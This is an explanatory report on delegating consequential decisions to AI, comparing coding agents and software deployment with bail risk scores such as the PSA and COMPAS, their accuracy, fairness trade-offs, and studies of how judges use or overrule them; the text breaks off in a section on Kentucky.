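# Whether AI systems will be used for consequential tasks such as writing critical software and setting bail

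## What is a consequential task, and what does delegating one to AI mean?

A consequential task is one in which an error can deprive someone of liberty, health, safety or livelihood, or can disable a service that many people depend on. Setting bail is one example, because a judge who misreads a case may jail a person who would have returned to court, or release one who then hurts somebody. Writing the software that runs a hospital network or an electricity grid is another. Courts and companies have delegated parts of such work to tables, formulas and computer programs for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) now lets them delegate much larger parts, up to a whole programming job.

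Delegation means giving an AI system part or all of a decision. The system might only advise a person, or it might act with nobody checking. The effect of delegating a task depends on how people did the work before, and judges and programmers work very differently.

### Between arrest and trial

In most of the United States, a person arrested and held by the police goes before a judge within one or two days. At this hearing, the judge decides only where the defendant will wait for trial, not whether the defendant is guilty. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, report that in many places the hearing lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes. The defendant often appears by video from the jail while the judge briefly reviews the case and the criminal record.

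The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, which is called release on recognizance. The judge can also attach conditions that cost nothing up front, such as reporting to a supervising officer, staying away from the alleged victim or wearing an electronic monitor. Otherwise, the judge can set money bail or, mostly for the most serious charges, detain the defendant with no offer of release.

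*The Statutory Framework of Pretrial Release* (Widgery, 2020), written for the National Conference of State Legislatures, describes several forms of money bail. Some courts require the full bail amount in cash, while others accept a deposit, often 10 percent. The court returns the money after the case, sometimes minus a fee, if the defendant has met the conditions of release. A defendant who cannot pay the court may turn to a commercial bondsman, who guarantees the full amount and charges a nonrefundable fee, typically 10 percent. Defendants who cannot arrange any of these payments stay in jail, even though a judge has set terms for their release.

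That group is large. Dobbie and Yang report that judges set money bail for 72 percent of felony defendants in the 75 largest counties in 2009. Nearly half of those defendants, 34 percent of the whole sample, did not pay and remained in jail, while judges ordered outright detention for only 4 percent. The figures are old because the federal government halted the series in 2009 over concerns about cost and representativeness, according to the Office of Justice Programs (2019). The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Pretrial Release* lists a successor as under development.

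Some states have changed their bail practices since then. Illinois became the first to abolish cash bail, in September 2023, and prosecutors there must now petition a judge to detain someone, according to Miller (2026) in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, a digest of Illinois news. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, judges still detained defendants in about two-thirds of the cases where prosecutors asked for it in May and June 2025, according to the prosecutor's own data. Nationally, Zeng (2026), in *Jail Inmates in 2024*, counts 450,700 unconvicted people in local jails in mid-2024, 68 percent of everyone held there.

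The judge mainly considers the risk that the defendant will miss court and the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime while free. For most of American history, only the first risk counted. Legislatures began to allow detention for dangerousness in the 1970s, and by 2021 the federal courts and at least 40 states explicitly considered public safety. Courts cannot observe every new crime, so researchers usually count new arrests. Of the felony defendants whom the 75 counties released in 2009, 17 percent missed a court date and 16 percent had a new arrest within a year.

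A judge weighs these risks against the defendant's liberty. Federal law presumes release unless the government proves danger or a risk of flight, and U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Release and Detention in the Federal Judiciary* adds that judges must consider the least restrictive conditions that would suffice. Detention can also harm defendants. Dobbie and Yang note that one in five detained felony defendants in the large counties were later acquitted or had their charges dismissed, and they quote a public defender whose clients can lose a job by missing one day.

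State laws have long directed judges to consider factors such as criminal history, missed hearings and ties to the community, and left them to weigh these from experience. A risk score, a number calculated from recorded facts, does part of this weighing by estimating how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. Widgery counted about two dozen tools that produce such scores across the states in 2020. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors, is among the best known.

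### How software reaches its users, and when it is critical

Programmers write software as text called source code. On a team, a programmer usually changes a separate copy of the code rather than the official one, then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the change into the official version. Automated tests run the changed program and compare its results with the expected ones. *Deploying code*, a guide from the widely used code-hosting service GitHub, lists builds, tests, code scanning and deployment checks among the conditions a project may require before a merge. A colleague also reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. Finally, the team deploys the new version by installing it on the servers or devices where people use it. Careful teams release it to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready in case they need to go back to it.

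Human review is an optional step in this sequence. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that lets an administrator require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a change. The owner of a software project decides who may change the program and can revise that decision in an afternoon, whereas statutes and court rules determine who may release a defendant.

Much software does little harm when it fails. To pick out the part that matters, the US government has a definition of critical software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in 2021 under an executive order on cybersecurity. A program qualifies if it, or a component on which it directly depends, has at least one of these attributes:

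- it runs with elevated privileges, or manages privileges
- it has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources
- it controls access to data, or to the technology that operates physical equipment
- it performs a function critical to trust, such as a security function
- it operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

Operating systems and web browsers qualify. The test mainly measures what an attacker could reach by taking over the program, not whether anyone would be hurt if the program simply broke.

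Safety-critical software is a separate category, which engineers identify by studying physical hazards. NASA applies the label to software that causes or contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, runs a safety-critical function, limits damage after an accident, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. Engineers also consider whether something else, such as a hardware barrier, would protect people if the software failed. The same code could therefore be safety-critical in one machine and not in another.

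Neither test was designed for a program such as an airline's crew scheduler, whose failure could strand thousands of passengers without endangering any of them. A broader definition is more useful for judging delegation. Under that definition, software is critical if its failure can endanger lives or disable essential services, or if many other systems depend on its security.

### Five degrees of delegation

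An automated bail score and a program that edits live software leave very different amounts of the decision to people. The table lists five degrees of delegation, and its last two bail examples are hypothetical.

| Degree | Bail | Software |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | A judge sees a defendant's estimated risk of missing court | An assistant explains what a piece of old code does before a programmer edits it |
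| The system recommends | A report advises release without payment | An AI reviewer proposes a correction, which the programmer accepts or rejects |
| The system sets the default | A table fixes the bail amount at booking, and it stands until a judge changes it | A scanner blocks a change that it flags as unsafe, unless an engineer overrules it |
| The system acts subject to veto | A program orders the release of low-scoring defendants unless a duty judge objects within two hours | A coding agent deploys a change while an engineer watches, able to stop or reverse it |
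| The system acts alone | A program orders release or detention and no official looks at the case | A coding agent repairs a live service overnight and nobody reviews the repair |

New York City's release assessment is a working example of a recommendation. *Updating the Data* (2026), from the city's Criminal Justice Agency, explains that the assessment scores eight factors and that the final score guides the advice given to the court. Defaults, such as bail schedules, are older and cruder. Santa Cruz County's *Pretrial Release Process* says that everyone who remains in custody after booking has a bail amount from a predetermined schedule. The Congressional Research Service notes that such schedules typically base bail on the charge rather than the individual's characteristics, so a defendant with the money can pay and leave.

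The degrees of delegation differ in what happens if the responsible person does nothing. If the system only provides information or a recommendation, nothing happens until the person decides. If it sets a default, that default stands. If the person has only a veto, the system carries out its own decision, so a distracted supervisor has in effect consented. In practice, a recommendation that a busy judge never questions works as a default, whatever the statute calls it. An override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, is the visible sign that a person is still deciding.

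Other scales use different levels. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, sorts tools into three: decision support only, human review required before any action, and fully automated. Those levels suit courts, where somebody normally signs an order, but they leave no obvious place for a system that proceeds unless somebody stops it, which is a natural way to run a coding agent. Warren and colleagues also summarise a five-level scale for AI agents, from a user who directs everything to a system that needs no human intervention.

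### Three kinds of system that share a name

People in this debate use "AI" for three different things. The simplest is a hand-built formula. Its designers choose the factors and how to combine them, often using statistics from past cases to set the weights. A clerk could work out the result on paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find in *Man and Machine* that most risk scores in use around the world appear to be of this type. It is debatable whether such formulas count as AI, but Warren and colleagues deliberately include them, partly because the early tools show how courts come to adopt new technology.

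In machine learning, a computer does more of the designing by fitting many versions of a formula to past cases and keeping the one whose predictions come closest to what happened. The result can capture patterns that nobody thought to specify, but it can be hard to explain to a defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced system of this kind in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that the method has little room to improve predictions in criminal justice, where the inputs are a short list of facts such as age, record and pending charges. It improves predictions most on rich data such as images, sound and text.

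Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model is a machine-learning system that is trained on vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools and run it in a loop in which the model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model receives the result and writes the next command. A coding agent does programming jobs this way, by reading files, editing them and running tests. An agent can issue any command its permissions allow, including ones its owner never thought of, whereas a risk-scoring system can only return a number on a fixed scale.

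Bail and software sit at opposite ends of this range. Warren and colleagues knew of no criminal justice tool that claimed to be agentic, and they advise against using one because it could obscure who is responsible for lasting harm. We can therefore learn little about coding agents from findings on the accuracy of bail scores. People also don't always delegate more of a decision to a more sophisticated system. A bail schedule is only a printed table, yet it sets the default for everyone booked into a jail, while a powerful language model may only explain code to a programmer.

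### Chance, severity and scope

Severity is the harm a failure does when it happens. It is separate from the chance of failure, and one can rise while the other falls. If a system makes N decisions, each with a chance p of going wrong and an average harm s when it does, the expected total harm is N × p × s. Better testing may lower p without changing s. A database backup doesn't prevent mistakes, but it lowers s by reducing the harm some of them do.

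Of the felony defendants released before trial in 2009, 17 percent missed a court date, but only 3 percent had still not returned to court a year after release. Most of those who missed a date therefore came back. A score that predicts missed dates treats a temporary lapse and a successful flight as the same event, so it measures the likelihood of a missed date but does not measure its severity. Similarly, a wrongful detention counts as one error whether it lasts a night or a month.

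Scope is how much a system is given to do, and it has four parts.

Length is the size of a single task, which researchers often measure by how long it would take a skilled person. Longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If an agent completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, it will finish a 100-step task without error only about 37 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't measure how serious a failure would be.

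The number of cases matters most when they share a fault. A tired judge's mistake usually affects one defendant, but a wrong weight in a risk score affects every defendant it applies to, in every court that uses the score. This could be counted as one severe failure or thousands of small ones.

Permissions are what the system can read, change, spend or delete. An agent that misunderstands an instruction will produce a bad report if it can only read files, but it can cause an outage if it has permission to alter the live database.

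The last part is how long a system runs unchecked. A defendant kept in jail by a faulty score loses a day if a judge reviews the decision the next morning, but may lose their home if nobody reviews it for a month. A software agent can do damage faster because it can issue hundreds of commands in the time an engineer takes to answer a phone.

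## How does a bail risk score work, and how accurate is it?

To calculate a bail risk score, a court employee looks up a few facts about a defendant, assigns points for each and adds them up. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has separate scores for missing court, a new arrest of any kind and a new arrest for violence. Its developers based it on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study of the PSA in New Mexico.

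### Nine facts from the record

The official guide, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, comes from the organisation that helps courts use the score. It lists nine factors:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- any prior misdemeanor conviction
- any prior felony conviction
- prior violent convictions
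- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates more than two years ago
- any prior sentence to incarceration.

Nothing else affects the result. Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) specifically rules out race, ethnicity and geography.

Staff find the answers in official databases. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids them to use juvenile records or anything the defendant tells them in an interview. It also sets detailed rules that can change a score. A missed hearing counts only if the court reacted, for example by issuing a warrant, and not if the court withdrew the warrant the same day. Two violent convictions from a single incident count as two. A pending charge counts even though nobody has proved it.

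Local officials draw up their own list of violent offenses, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022) prohibits any change to the formula's factors, points or scales.

### Scoring one defendant

In this invented example, police arrest a 22-year-old man for theft while he is awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has one misdemeanor conviction, for trespassing, which brought a fine but no jail sentence. Eight months ago he missed a hearing and the judge issued a warrant. The table applies the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to his record. A dash means that the factor is not used in that total.

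| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | – | – |
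| No sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4 of 7** | **7 of 13** | **2 of 7** |
| **Result** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **5 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **No flag** |

Official tables convert the totals into the results in the last row. The violence total produces only a yes-or-no flag, which is yes at 4 points or more. Age affects that total only for someone aged 20 or younger who faces a violent charge.

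Small changes in the record would change his score a lot. If the police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, his points for new arrest would drop from 7 to 5 and his score from 5 to 4. If the prosecutor had instead dropped the shoplifting case a week before the theft, his points would drop from 7 to 4 and his score from 5 to 3.

These scores don't come with a recommendation for the judge, so before a court system starts using the PSA, local officials must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores with conditions of release. The formula is the same everywhere, but each community decides how much risk it will accept and what to do about it. One county might pair this man's scores with text-message reminders and a monthly phone call, while a neighbouring county might pair them with weekly meetings and an electronic monitor. Severson and colleagues note that San Francisco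 added rules that raise the supervision level for certain charges above the level based on the scores alone.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

A score can be accurate in more than one sense. The most common measure, AUC (area under the curve), reflects how well the scores rank people who have a new arrest above people who don't. For example, five defendants might be released, two with scores of 5 and 3 who later have a new arrest, and three with scores of 4, 3 and 1 who don't. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second makes six pairs. The person with the new arrest has the higher score in four pairs, the lower score in one and the same score in one. The tie counts as half, so the AUC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

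Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match actual rates of new arrests. If a formula is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 people with an estimated 20 percent chance of a new arrest will be arrested again. A formula can rank defendants well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every estimate from a well-calibrated formula would leave the order of the defendants and the AUC unchanged, but the estimates would all be too low.

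A PSA score is a position on a scale, not a probability, so a court needs outcome data to learn what a 5 means. In the New Mexico sample, 37 percent of people who scored 4 for missing court missed a court date, and 34 percent of those who scored 5 for new arrest had a new arrest or charge. The invented defendant has the second-highest score for new arrest, but about two out of three people in the sample with that score had no new arrest or charge.

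A threshold is the score at which officials start treating people as high risk. The next table uses the counts that Severson and colleagues published for 10,872 felony cases to show what three thresholds would do.

| "High risk" starts at | Share of all defendants labelled | Share of those with a new arrest whom the label catches | Share of those with no new arrest who get the label anyway | Share of labelled people who have a new arrest |
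|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 54% | 28% | 32% |
| 5 | 15% | 29% | 12% | 37% |
| 6 | 7% | 15% | 5% | 40% |

The fourth column is the false positive rate. Raising the threshold wrongly labels fewer people but misses more of those who will have a new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing between these errors is a question of values, which can't be settled with data. We can still calculate what a choice implies. Suppose a court detains everyone who scores 6, and 40 percent of them would otherwise have had a new arrest. For every four arrests it prevents, the court jails six people needlessly. That is worthwhile only if one new arrest does at least one and a half times as much harm as one needless detention.

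At all three thresholds, most people with the high-risk label have no new arrest. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had earlier supported the tools, makes this a central complaint in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), objecting that the tools label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021), Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that judges will estimate risk with or without a tool, so the fair comparison is with unaided judgment rather than perfection. That is a good answer to the charge of inaccuracy but a weaker one to the complaint about labels, because a court could replace a score of 5 with "about two in three people like this have no new arrest".

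### Why a rule that predicts nobody can look accurate

The simplest measure of accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is misleading when the outcome is rare. In the New Mexico sample, about 94 percent of defendants had no new arrest for violence. A rule that predicted no such arrests would be right about 94 percent of the time but would identify none of the defendants who were arrested for violence.

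The PSA's violence flag does worse on this measure. It marked 1,388 people, of whom about 176 had a new violent arrest and 1,212 did not. Of the 9,484 people without a flag, about 446 had a violent arrest. As a prediction of violence, the flag was right in roughly 85 percent of cases, nine points below a rule that predicts no one will have a violent arrest.

Yet the flag is informative, since 12.7 percent of people with a flag were arrested for a violent offense, compared with 4.7 percent of people without one. A judge could reasonably want to know that somebody belongs to a group with almost three times the risk of people who weren't flagged. The judge would also need to know that about seven out of eight flagged people had no violent arrest, and that more than two-thirds of the people who did have one weren't flagged. The problem is worse in samples that include minor cases, because violent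 arrests are rarer. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin put the typical rate of violent rearrest before trial at between less than 1 percent and 3 percent.

### What validation studies have found

Researchers validate a score by comparing it with what later happened to people whose data was not used to build it. In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2021), Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, and judged their accuracy acceptable. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if we pick one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the first will have the higher risk score about two times in three, counting ties as half.

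The New Mexico results fall in and around this range. By the benchmarks that Severson and colleagues use, the AUC was good for missed court appearances (0.713), fair for new arrests (0.678) and poor for the violence flag (0.584). The flag scores lower partly because violence is rare, and partly because a yes-or-no result loses detail that a six-point scale would keep.

Results also vary from place to place. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson examined 22,387 felony cases from New Mexico's largest county and found AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69. The violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants, and the age factors had almost no relationship with the outcomes. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advised the county to use the missed-court score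 only for decisions about services. A court that adopts the PSA based on the national figures therefore doesn't know how well it will work locally.

Most of this evidence is about how well scores rank defendants by risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that very few validation studies report calibration, though judges need it to tell how much risk a score represents. Two counties can have the same AUC but different levels of risk. In New Mexico, the AUC for predicting missed court dates was 0.70 in both judicial districts in the study, but 35 percent of defendants missed court in one and 21 percent in the other. Defendants in the first district had somewhat higher scores on average, which would explain part of the gap.

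### The defendants nobody can check

All these studies can test the score only on people whom judges released. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss court or commit a crime in the community, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

Suppose 100 defendants have the highest score. A judge releases 50 of them, and 20 of those are arrested again, so a validation study records a rearrest rate of 40 percent. The other 50 stay in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them might have been arrested again if released. The true rate for all 100 could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent, and a larger study of released defendants would not narrow that range.

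The study may well understate the risk of a high score, because judges see facts missing from the nine factors, such as a threat against a witness. If they use those facts well, the high scorers they release are safer than the ones they detain. Supervision can have a similar effect. If reminders and check-ins get a high-risk defendant to court, the study counts that person as a wrong prediction. Severson and colleagues adjusted for supervision in part of their analysis, and the scores still predicted the outcomes, but no such adjustment can show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

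Poor records also weaken the evidence. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases and kept about a fifth of them, largely because jails had lost their release logs or filled them in by hand. They excluded people who stayed in custody throughout, yet one of their tables lists only 83 percent of the final sample as released before trial. If some detained people remained in the sample, the reported success rates are too high. Race was missing for 65 percent of the sample, so the study could not test whether the PSA works equally well for different racial groups.

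### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about race and risk scores concerns a different product, COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant). It scores defendants from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire they answer. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

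ProPublica's "Machine Bias" opens with two people accused of petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, got a COMPAS risk score of 8 and had no new charges in the next two years. Vernon Prater, who is white and had served five years for armed robbery, got a 3 and went on to commit a major theft. This comparison is weak evidence because COMPAS ranked only about 64 percent of pairs of defendants correctly, so anyone could find thousands of pairs in the wrong order.

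The statistics are much stronger. The table is based on counts from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which treats any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
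| Low score among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures but relied on different ones. ProPublica used the two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe rejected this analysis and cited the last row of the table. A higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, so the score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

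### Why both standards cannot hold

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. Call the share of a group that has a new arrest the base rate, b. Call the share of high-risk labels that prove correct the predictive value, PPV. The false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) must then satisfy

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

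The equation follows from counting people. If 50 people in a group of 100 will have a new arrest, and 60 percent of those 50 are labeled, then 30 people are labeled correctly. If those 30 make up 60 percent of all labels, there are 50 labels in total, and the other 20 fall on people who will have no new arrest. The next table repeats the count for a group with a lower base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
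|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will have a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly labelled high risk (60% of these) | 30 | 12 |
| All labels, if 60% are correct | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 20 | 8 |
| Will have no new arrest | 50 | 80 |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **10%** |

The labels are correct equally often in both groups and identify the same share of future arrests, but the false positive rate is four times as high in Group A. To lower that rate to 10 percent while still correctly labeling 30 people, the designers would have to cut the wrong labels in Group A from 20 to 5. Then 86 percent of labels in Group A would be correct, compared with 60 percent in Group B, and a judge would have reason to interpret the same label differently depending on the group.

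Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that applies to probability scores without a threshold. It has three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will not. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of those who will not reoffend, and y the average score of those who will. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − b)x + by = b, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b). If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). They add that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

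This result applies to any risk estimate, including a judge's private one, so abolishing scores would not remove the conflict. It would also make the errors harder to count.

It also doesn't show that COMPAS was harmless. Chouldechova calculated the effect of giving people with high scores a harsher penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If a higher-risk score in Broward County had meant ten more days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have served about two more days on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. If the score had instead led to help with transport or housing, they would have received more help on average. The unfairness of unequal error rates therefore depends heavily on what the local matrix assigns to people with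 high scores.

The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, and police may arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that official records have this bias but observe that judges rely on the same records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's journalists had wrongly kept some reoffenders in their data, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting this mistake lowers the predictive values but barely changes the error rates that ProPublica's story focused on.

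Two other problems have received less attention. The data only partly test COMPAS as a bail tool, because they track new arrests over two years, much longer than most defendants wait for trial. The score was also not calibrated by sex. Among people rated high risk, 61 percent of men but only 48 percent of women had a new arrest, according to Larson and colleagues. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

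### Why the formulas stay simple

COMPAS is often described as artificial intelligence, and the company has published little about how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome. The designers seem to have rounded those estimates to whole numbers so that staff could add them up. Adding them is only an approximation, since the effects on the odds multiply in the regression.

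Studies that compare machine learning with older techniques for predicting crime give mixed results, as one would expect with so few inputs. The same missing outcomes and lost jail logs would also affect a more complex model.

Simple scores are also easier for defendants to challenge. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that defendants must be able to see and contest their scores. The lawyer for the invented 22-year-old could check his nine answers in a few minutes. If the court had withdrawn his warrant on the day it was issued, the missed hearing should not count, and his missed-court score would fall from 4 to 3. Such an error would be much harder to find in a model that averages hundreds of decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this opacity has helped keep machine learning out of the courts.

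A fixed formula can fit local data poorly, however. When Severson and colleagues ran two machine-learning methods on the New Mexico data, missed hearings from more than two years ago were the most useful predictor of missing court, and recent ones were among the least useful. The PSA gives at most one point for the old ones and up to four for the recent ones. The machine-learning rankings are rough because the factors overlap, but they suggest that different weights might suit New Mexico better. The core requirements don't allow its courts to change the weights.

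## What changes when judges are shown risk scores?

A risk score can rank defendants accurately without improving judges' decisions. A judge may already know what the score adds, may ignore it, or may overrule it in the wrong cases. Researchers therefore study separately whether an algorithm deciding alone would make better choices than judges, and whether judges make better choices when they have its advice. Courts have mostly adopted scores as advice, so the second question is closer to what they do, but much of the enthusiasm for scores is based on answers to the first.

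### Would an algorithm decide better than a judge?

The best-known test is a simulation based on bail decisions in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a machine-learning model on past cases and compared its choices with the judges' actual decisions. The model combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and ranks defendants by risk. The simulated court then jails the riskiest defendants first.

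To score that court, the researchers had to estimate how defendants jailed by the real judges would have behaved if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the researchers used the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. A defendant jailed by a strict judge will often resemble one released by a lenient judge, and the released defendant's behavior is on record. No such comparison was available for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much the judges knew that was not in the data.

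The simulated court could cut crime by up to an estimated 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates. The journal version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) adds that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the court could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

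Most of the improvement came from decisions about the riskiest defendants. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. The extra people jailed by strict judges came from all levels of risk, rather than being the next riskiest. Judges seem to have put too much weight on the current charge, since they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

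The law limited judges to considering the risk of misconduct, though they may have had other goals, such as keeping a parent at home or a worker in a job. The gains held in a check that allowed for employment and marital status. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes in prediction. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, replacing the judges' decisions where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving judges alone. Whether replacing every decision was better depended on the weight given to release and to misconduct. The New York data are therefore stronger evidence for correcting particular errors than for removing the judge.

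### When judges overrule a score already in use

No judge in that simulation had seen the model's predictions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had worked with a risk score for years. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The score resembles the PSA and uses the same 1-to-6 scales. The accompanying recommendation is to detain anyone who scores 6 on the new-arrest scale and release everyone else, sometimes with check-ins.

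Judges went against the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the people recommended for release and released 54 percent of those recommended for detention. The recommendations still had some influence, because the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

A lenient judge may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk but override it to release more people. To separate leniency from disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

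Some of the people in that lowest-scoring 80 percent had stayed in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, they again relied on chance, because defendants arrested at the same time and place could come before any of several judges, depending on the shift. Suppose that judges who release 80 percent of a group see misconduct from 12 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see 13 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 14 percent at full release, which estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including those who were jailed. Angelova and colleagues drew such a line for the defendants below each of several score cut-offs. Without this step, they would have had to assume the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, which put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm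 anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing people for release at random, with a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way.

The surprising comparison with random release follows from two averages. Among the defendants judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, an estimated 14.7 percent would have. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of those detained would have committed misconduct. On this estimate, judges were detaining people who were less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. But if the true average for all defendants were just one percentage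 point higher, the figure for those detained would rise to about 15 percent, close to the rate among those released.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. It held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In every subgroup they tested, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse.

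The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, and this was not just luck, since judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. These judges overruled the score about as often as their colleagues. A court would gain from letting them keep overruling it while holding the rest to the recommendation, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Experience, party and legal training did not predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that result was barely statistically significant and came from testing several characteristics.

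### Kentucky: the same scores with new advice

Kentucky, which has used pretrial scores since 1976, provides evidence on whether advice improves judges' decisions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version in force in 2011, which had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. Judges saw only whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In the spring of 2011, 90 percent of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 percent of those defendants without money bail.

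In June 2011 the legislature passed a law recommending no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and making no recommendation for high-risk ones. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that Stevenson's 2018 evaluation found that judges' use of the scores rose sharply and then, as official support faded, fell just as sharply. A study of only the first months would have reported a successful reform.

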